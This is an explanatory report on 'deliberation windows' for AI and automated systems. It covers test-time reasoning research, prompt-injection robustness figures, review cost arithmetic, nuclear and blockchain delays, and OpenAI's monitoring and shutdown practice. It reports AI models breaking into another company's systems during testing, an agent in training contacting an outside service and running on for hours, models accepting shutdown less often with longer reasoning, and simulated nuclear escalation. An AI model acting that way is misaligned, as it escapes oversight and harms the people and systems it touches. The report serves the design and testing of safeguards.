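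These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Neither article sets a minimum review time or limits how many cases one person may handle. A bank could give trained staff full power to overrule its credit software and still send them far more applications than they could read. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight, and records of how long each review took would be useful evidence.

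## Letting the machine itself think for longer

If reviewers make poor use of extra time, a company could give the time to the machine instead, but this helps only if the machine computes during it. A language model computes while it reads or writes text. If a bank's software holds a payment for an hour, the model that proposed the payment does nothing more about it unless somebody runs the model again. New information may arrive during the wait, but it makes no difference until the model reads it.

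Test-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to work out an answer. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word, rather than in seconds. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways to increase it. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024. It can also search through partial solutions, correct its own work over several rounds, or produce many answers and take the most common one. It can generate those answers in parallel, doing ten times the work with little extra delay.

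### How accuracy grows with computation

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two freely downloadable models reasoned about 60 problems from an American mathematics competition. They cut the reasoning off at a set number of tokens, and if a model began to finish early, they added "Wait" to keep it going. This sets both a minimum and a maximum, much as the response signal does in experiments on people.

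| Tokens of reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-32B, correct | s1-32B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

This curve climbs and then flattens, like the human one, but it also dips at the end. For the DeepSeek model, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 percentage points, doubling again added 7.3, and a third doubling added only 1.1.

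The dip is weak evidence that long reasoning does harm. One problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points, so the DeepSeek model's 0.9-point drop is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also count 79 answers that changed from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and 24 that changed from wrong to right. These counts cannot come from a single run through the 60 problems, because the net loss of 55 would be more than the model had solved.

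The UK's AI Security Institute tested much larger token budgets on six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added 11.7 points on a sample of 12 very hard mathematics problems, and raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9 points on expert questions from many fields. On medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to ten million added only 0.3 points. The models could submit an answer many times, and a run counted as a success if any submission was right, so part of the gain came from more attempts.

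Every model also reaches a point where more computation stops improving its accuracy. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 19 models levelled off early on easy tests and later on hard ones, and that more computation did not solve problems beyond a model's ability. Better models can have a higher limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' mathematics test, the two oldest models levelled off first, while the newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

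Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make mistakes. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, asked five small and medium-sized models to add up lists of numbers. The models wrote more for longer lists, yet their chance of getting the sum right fell roughly exponentially as the lists grew, as expected if each extra number carried its own small risk of a mistake. That risk would be about 0.3 per cent per number for the largest model and nearly 4 per cent for the smallest.

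### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

The clearest cases of harm from longer reasoning come from tasks that researchers designed to produce it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count, for example, an apple and an orange, in questions that also contained irrelevant mathematical puzzles or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with mathematical distractions and to about 80 per cent with code, and it increasingly tried to use everything in the question.

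OpenAI's models mostly ignored such distractions but could go wrong when a question resembled a well-known problem. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models tended to start calculating as they would for the familiar birthday puzzle.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

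Some of the largest falls in accuracy may come from the same selection problem that affects studies of chess players. Gema and colleagues took five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the short ones with the long ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. The fall did not appear when the researchers asked for a particular length instead, so the model may have written more on the runs where it was already confused. Claude Opus 4 got worse with length in both comparisons, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of its errors.

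On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. A company therefore can't assume that long reasoning is either harmful or safe without testing several lengths on its own task.

There is less evidence on models from 2026. McFadyen and colleagues' main curves cannot show a decline, because a correct submission still counts if the model later replaces it. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. The fall was largest on the medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. But on one set of software repairs, models that found the right answer kept it.

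### Whether longer reasoning makes a model safer

A model that reads emails or web pages may encounter text planted to mislead it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether two early versions of o1 resisted such attacks better when they reasoned for longer. In one test, the model had to solve a sum while an attacker used planted text to try to make it answer 42. More reasoning often drove the attacker's success rate towards zero.

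Longer reasoning did not reliably help when the rule was unclear. Attackers who wanted harmful advice could often find a wording that did not plainly break the rules, and more reasoning did not settle whether such a request was allowed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra computation helps most in models that already resist attacks well, so it is a poor substitute for training a model to resist them.

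Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same kind of benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack.

Results from 2026 do not settle whether reasoning helps a web-browsing agent resist prompt injection. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts with reasoning on and no safeguards, 0.5 per cent with safeguards added, and none with reasoning off. If the safeguards were also on in the last case, turning reasoning off lowered the success rate by only half a percentage point. No attack worked on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios,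 according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Improvements to the model and its safeguards seem to have mattered far more than the length of its reasoning.

Another danger is that a model will help a user who openly asks for something harmful. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model complied with fewer harmful requests as researchers shortened the reasoning, and with the fewest when they turned it off. This measure leaves out whether a model still helps with harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

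Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured how often four open models complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones. Turning reasoning on changed the outcome for at most 30 per cent of requests. No model improved on both measures. Three became more willing to help with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both.

The outcome was often predictable before the model had done much reasoning. Ri and colleagues used a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would refuse a request, and they were right 76 to 88 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Once a fifth of the reasoning was fixed, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. This resembles people who settle on an answer early and then wait for the signal to give it. The models were fairly small,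 though, and an early decision does no harm when the request is obviously innocent or obviously dangerous.

Longer reasoning can also change what a model says about itself. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while the share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72 to 76 per cent. Answers to most of their other safety questions showed no clear trend. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers don't show what either model would do if somebody tried to switch it off.

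### A deadline that changed the stakes

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, nine open-ended and 12 with a deadline. Each action had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median score for GPT-5.2's most extreme action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A score of 175 means moving nuclear weapons towards the front, while 900 lies between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning. This difference does not necessarily show that AI models become reckless when they have too little time to think.

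On every turn of every game, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then chose its own, so the deadline did not shorten the models' reasoning. The deadline ended the game after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. A player who was behind near the end therefore had a reason to gamble. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and used a nuclear weapon. The result concerns incentives. To test thinking time, Payne would have had to keep the rules the same and vary how much the models could reason.

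Even the effect of the deadline is uncertain, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, both sides were told that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. GPT-5.2's two medians come from only six and eight results. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised the score to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4's median stayed at about 850 with or without a deadline.

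Anyone who sets a time limit for an AI agent should consider what the agent loses when time runs out. If an unfinished task counts as a total failure, the agent may choose a drastic last-minute action over stopping.

### When extra computation can replace a human pause

Extra computation is most useful when the model already has the information it needs to find its mistake. It may find an arithmetic error or a missed condition. If it can also run tests or look up records, it can gather evidence that isn't in the request.

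Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five separate answers will be right about 68 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, because something in the question misleads it, the majority will be right only about 32 per cent of the time.

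Anthropic has studied what share of models' errors is random rather than consistent. In models from the summer of 2025, that share was higher when the models reasoned for longer, which would make voting more useful on long tasks. However, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the study's conclusion. The main experiment grouped questions by how much reasoning the models used on them. Harder questions draw more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern.

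Outside feedback can greatly improve a model's success rate. On the expert questions in McFadyen and colleagues' study, letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't told and had to judge for themselves whether they were finished. Feedback made no significant difference on three of the other four tests. It was also always correct, which a human reviewer's feedback would not be.

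When a program can test the result, as it can with much computer code, more computation and a good test may make a pause for human review unnecessary. More computation may not help when the mistake is in the instruction. For example, a model told to delete the wrong customer's records may check its work for an hour and still delete them, and a second copy given the same instruction would probably agree. Someone who can phone the customer might find the mistake in a minute, so a company should use the delay for that call.

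## Designing and testing a deliberation window for an automated system

A company that wants a deliberation window has to choose which actions to hold, since nobody will phone a customer about every record a program changes. It also has to decide how long to hold those actions, who or what checks them, what the checker sees, and what happens if nobody answers.

### Which actions to hold

An action is a good candidate for a hold if it would be hard to undo, if a mistake would do serious damage, or if the program rarely does anything like it. Deleting files that have no backup can't be undone, and in practice neither can emailing 50,000 customers. A first payment to a new supplier at 3 a.m. is more likely to be wrong than the 200th payment to an old one. Waiting is most useful before an irreversible action, so a designer should first try to make the action reversible. For example, if the program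 moves files to a bin that empties after 30 days, hardly anyone needs to review deletions.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends letting an AI agent read data freely, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It recommends sorting actions into these categories with fixed rules rather than a language model, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead the model. AWS sells tools for building such approvals, and the guide gives no measurements of how well they work.

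A simple test shows whether a hold is worthwhile. Hold an action if

chance of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of review + cost of delay.

Suppose a harmful action would cost $1 million, a review costs $2, and reviewers stop 14 per cent of harmful proposals, about the rate among Anthropic's testers. Each review saves $14 on average if one action in 10,000 is harmful, but only $0.14, less than the review costs, if one in a million is. Ignoring the cost of delay, reviews break even when about one action in 70,000 is harmful.

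A filter can make reviews worthwhile even when harm is very rare. Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and a filter flags 1 per cent of all actions, including 80 per cent of the harmful ones. About one flagged action in 12,500 is then harmful, and each $2 review avoids about $11 in losses on average. Over a million actions, the company spends $20,000 on reviews and avoids $112,000 in losses. Reviewing every action would cost $2 million and avoid $140,000 in losses.

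With the filter, the company can still expect to lose $888,000 per million actions. A backup that halved the damage from each mistake would save $500,000 without any review. The window is worth having in this example, but it shouldn't be the main protection.

The same test counts against reviewing every low-risk change, as AWS suggests. If a bad change costs $100 to fix, a $2 review pays for itself only if at least about one change in seven is bad.

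The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. If a company's program has completed 30,000 actions without an accident, that record is still compatible with a rate of about one in 10,000, and at that rate each review in the example saves $14. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below the break-even point, the company would need about 210,000 actions without an accident.

### How long, who checks and what they see

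A longer window is worthwhile only if it raises the catch rate enough to justify the extra delay. For the flagged actions in the example, the average loss before any review is $80. If lengthening the window from one minute to ten raised the catch rate from 14 to 25 per cent, it would save $8.80 per action, so the extra nine minutes would have to cost less than that.

Much of the window may pass before anyone looks at the proposed action. If a reviewer needs four minutes to check a payment but takes eight to reach a computer, a ten-minute window is too short. AWS recommends naming somebody else to contact when the first reviewer is unavailable. Once a reviewer has finished checking, holding the action longer makes sense only if new information or another objection might arrive.

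A program can do the first check. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that checks the whole series of actions rather than each one alone. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user understands the task but also wants it finished, so an independent reviewer may be better for a large payment.

A second reviewer can also help. Two reviewers who each catch 14 per cent of harmful actions would together catch 26 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example, the second review would save nearly $10 per flagged action and cost $2. The gain would shrink if both reviewers missed the same actions, or if each read less carefully because they relied on the other.

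AWS says reviewers need to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences as well as the proposed action. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written account of its thinking is not always accurate, so the screen should also show facts that the agent didn't write, such as the number of records the command would delete and the date of their last backup.

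### If nobody answers

AWS says the safe fallback is typically to block the action, but the numbers vary from case to case. If nobody has reviewed the action, the catch rate no longer matters, and the company should block it when the chance of harm times the loss exceeds the cost of blocking a harmless action. In the example, that means blocking a flagged action if a mistaken block costs less than $80, and an average unflagged action only if a mistaken block costs less than about $0.20.

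A designer can also choose a response between going ahead and stopping. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let regulators order a company to slow down, limit access to, suspend or shut down a model, depending on the threat (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). On a smaller scale, an agent whose request has expired could keep reading files but lose permission to change them.

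Stopping isn't always safe. A program that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and one that controls a cooling pump must not switch the pump off while it waits. The designer has to find a state in which the system can wait without doing damage.

The three designs below handle this differently:

| Design | Length | During the window | If people do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
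| Nuclear safety systems | About 30 minutes | Automatic systems protect the plant | The plant stays safe for at least that long |
| Blockchain time locks | Often days or weeks | The change or withdrawal waits | It can go ahead |
| OpenAI's top-priority alerts | 30 minutes | The suspect activity continues | It continues unless an automatic stop works |

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

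Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear plants to need no human action for about the first 30 minutes of a fault. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that operators may start a safety system themselves during that time, and may step in if one fails. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly.

ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle, and the figure does not come from measuring how long operators need. The principle makes engineers build systems with enough capacity to cope without operators. It is based on the assumption that people make the most mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once.

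Engineers still have to check that 30 minutes is enough. They estimate when operators will have understood the fault and planned a response, how long the response will take, and the latest time it can still work. If operators need 40 minutes to get ready, the safety case cannot assume they will act after 30. ONR allows less time for simple cases, such as a crane driver who hears an alarm and only has to stop the crane.

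German rules and the association of western European nuclear regulators use the same 30-minute principle. The association counts from the start of the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the control room shows that a safety system is needed. International guidance suggests 60 minutes for work outside the control room, because someone has to walk there.

The American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, relies less on a single figure. Its 1994 edition gave a minimum diagnosis time for each class of plant condition. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), explains how to calculate and check the time an action needs.

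In 1996, the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey changed its procedure for switching emergency cooling to another water supply, leaving operators 11.3 minutes to complete the switch after a small leak. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that the plant lacked adequate evidence that this was enough time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close. The plant's training simulator could not reproduce that failure.

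There is less evidence that waiting makes operators more reliable. NRC's *Item B-17* describes a 1982 analysis that assumed trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The analysis reported very large uncertainties. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, partly because operators' training and procedures had improved.

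The nuclear design works because the protective action comes before the deliberation. A company could do the same with an AI agent by cutting off its network access as soon as an alarm sounds, then giving staff 30 minutes to decide whether to restore access. The method requires a safe state that the machine can reach without human help.

### Time locks on blockchain code

A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single company controls. Programs on it can move money without a bank, so mistakes and thefts can be hard to reverse. Some developers therefore add a time lock, which delays a change or withdrawal for a set period.

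In June 2016 a thief took about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). But the fund's code kept the thief from withdrawing the money for about 27 days. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, announced this on 17 June in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) and proposed a software change that would freeze the money before the delay ended.

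That first plan, a freeze due to start on 30 June, failed after Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum soft fork DoS vector* (2016) reported a flaw in it two days earlier. The thief still had to wait at least 17 more days before starting to withdraw the money. A contemporary account in the AI Incident Database says the freeze would not go ahead and support was growing for a hard fork, a more drastic change to the ledger's rules. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) set out a plan to move the money, and the network carried it out on 20 July.

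The fork came a few days after the original 27 days had ended, so its success also depended on the withdrawal taking time. A one-week delay would not have been enough, because the first remedy failed and people needed time to agree on another. Designers usually estimate the time needed for only one remedy.

The delay saved the money only because everyone could see the theft, many people had money at stake, and together they could change the ledger. A company whose program sends money to a criminal has no comparable way to take it back.

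A time lock can also make an accident worse. In 2021 a faulty upgrade caused Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, to pay out more than $90 million by mistake (Morris, 2021, *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*). Blockworks reports that changes went through review, a vote and a time lock, partly to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. Any repair would therefore take at least seven days. Founder Robert Leshner said nobody could turn off the payments in the meantime (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*).

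The faulty upgrade had gone through the same process, but nobody caught the mistake during the delay, which then slowed the repair. Compound could have kept the time lock for most changes while letting a small group pause payments immediately. If that group could only pause payments, anyone who misused the power could interrupt the service but not steal the money.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models broke into another company's systems during testing in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that programs watch the models and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless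 they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong but cannot explain the alert has to pause the activity, whereas under many approval systems the same reviewer would probably click "yes". This should raise the catch rate but also cause more unnecessary pauses. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation it monitors.

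But the activity can continue while the teams investigate. OpenAI separately aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding a concern. Even if everybody met the targets, almost an hour could pass between that finding and the pause, and a fast program can do a great deal in that time.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an alert went out about 12 minutes after an agent in training first contacted an outside service. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was a top-priority alert, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

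The rapid acknowledgement made little difference because the next step failed. A company should therefore measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the activity stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. This shortens the last step, but someone still has to decide to intervene in time. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

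### The case against windows

A deliberation window can help an attacker. If security software detects an intruder but has to wait ten minutes before blocking them, the intruder has ten more minutes to copy files. Yet blocking the wrong connection could cut a hospital off from its patient records. One compromise is to let the software block the connection immediately for 15 minutes, after which a person decides whether to extend the block. Because the person reviews the block only after it has happened, this works only if a short block does little damage.

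Compound's repair had to wait because its rules imposed the same delay on urgent fixes as on any other change. An exception for emergencies would help, but people under pressure may start calling ordinary work urgent. The company could require a second person to review each exception the next day, so that the review doesn't hold up the urgent work.

A company that holds every order for a minute may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, even if all the companies would be better off with the same delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) discusses OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training that summer and argues that market pressure will affect how long such pauses last. It also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that laboratories need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. A pause that ends only when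 specific tests have passed would be harder to shorten under pressure than one that depends on a manager's judgement.

Reviewers may also feel pressure to approve. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checks 20 flagged actions a day would see a harmful one about every 625 working days. Colleagues will complain about unnecessary delays far more often. If a manager praises only fast reviews, reviewers will probably work quickly however long the window is.

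The strongest objection is that a weak window may encourage a company to take more risks. In the example, the filter and reviewers together stop only about 11 per cent of harmful actions. If managers respond to these safeguards by letting the program take twice as many equally dangerous actions, expected losses will rise by nearly 80 per cent.

### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

Nuclear launch decisions are the hardest case because waiting and acting could both be catastrophic. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After the military detects and assesses an attack, a president who wants to launch before the missiles land may have less than ten minutes to decide.

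In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. He used knowledge the system didn't have, but he had only minutes to decide and could not be sure.

Because attacks are rare, even a good warning system is hard to trust. If a real attack happened once in 1,000 years and a convincing false warning once in ten years, only about one warning in 100 would be real. A leader who launched after every warning would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a decade.

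Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The same month, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

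These statements rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but they do not guarantee time to think. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in five seconds is still involved in the decision. To make human control meaningful, governments would also have to agree on what the officer must be able to check and what happens if there isn't time to check it.

As in the nuclear plant, it may be better to build the system so that nobody has to act in the first 30 minutes. A country that could retaliate from submarines after an attack can wait until it knows whether a warning is real, while a country with a few missiles in known locations has more reason to fear losing them if it waits. Software that assesses a warning faster could give leaders more time to decide, but only if commanders don't respond by making the decision earlier.

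### Testing a window

A company can't judge a deliberation window by waiting for disasters. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the window prevents 14 per cent of the damage, an experiment would need about 7.4 million actions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If one action in a million is harmful, each group would need about 745 million.

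The company can run a much smaller test by planting errors. It inserts harmful proposals that look real but cannot be carried out, and counts how many the reviewers stop. It should base these proposals on past mistakes and near misses, and include some that are hard to spot. It should also check how often reviewers stop sound proposals, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score perfectly.

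To find out whether the length of the window matters, the company should randomly assign reviewers to different lengths, such as one minute and ten. For catch rates *p* and *q*, the number of planted errors needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)².

A test needs about 200 planted errors per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 14 and 25 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. By the same standard, it needs about 610 per group to tell 14 from 20 per cent, but only about 22 to tell 14 from 50 per cent.

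These figures assume that each planted error is an independent test. If each reviewer sees ten, that reviewer's results will be correlated, because a careful reviewer tends to catch several and a careless one hardly any. A modest correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement from 200 to 380 planted errors per group.

Planting errors too often would make reviewers unusually alert, but planting them rarely makes the test slow. If a team reviews 500 actions a day and one in 100 is a planted error, the team will need 80 working days to review 400 planted errors. Even at that rate, reviewers may catch a larger share of errors than they would in normal work, where harmful actions are much rarer.

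The company should count the actions that reviewers stop separately from those that the default stops. Suppose reviewers don't get to half of all requests before the window closes, and the system blocks those automatically. If reviewers catch 14 per cent of the planted errors they do see, the window will stop 57 per cent of all planted errors, but reviewers will have caught only 7 per cent. The system will also have blocked half of the harmless actions.

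An experiment that changes only the window's length cannot show whether reviewers needed more time or more information. A third group could have the one-minute window and a screen with more information, such as the date of the last backup. If that group does as well as the ten-minute group, the company can improve its checks without the longer delay.

The company should also record how often reviewers cancel or change an action, then track what happens over the following weeks. If staff resubmit most of the cancelled actions unchanged and get them approved, the window has mainly delayed them. The company should count the approved actions that somebody later had to undo as well.

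Workarounds may not appear in the review records, so after introducing the window, the company should check whether more payments fall just below the limit, whether staff give agents broader permissions, and whether work moves to tools without a window. AWS warns against approving all future actions of a given type, which would remove human review from them. The analysis should keep every action in the group the company assigned it to, even if people withdrew it or took it elsewhere.

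The company should test the stopping mechanism separately by sending an unannounced alert at an inconvenient time, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and measuring how long a harmless practice task keeps running. It should then repeat the drill with the automatic stop turned off, because staff at OpenAI had to end the September run by hand.
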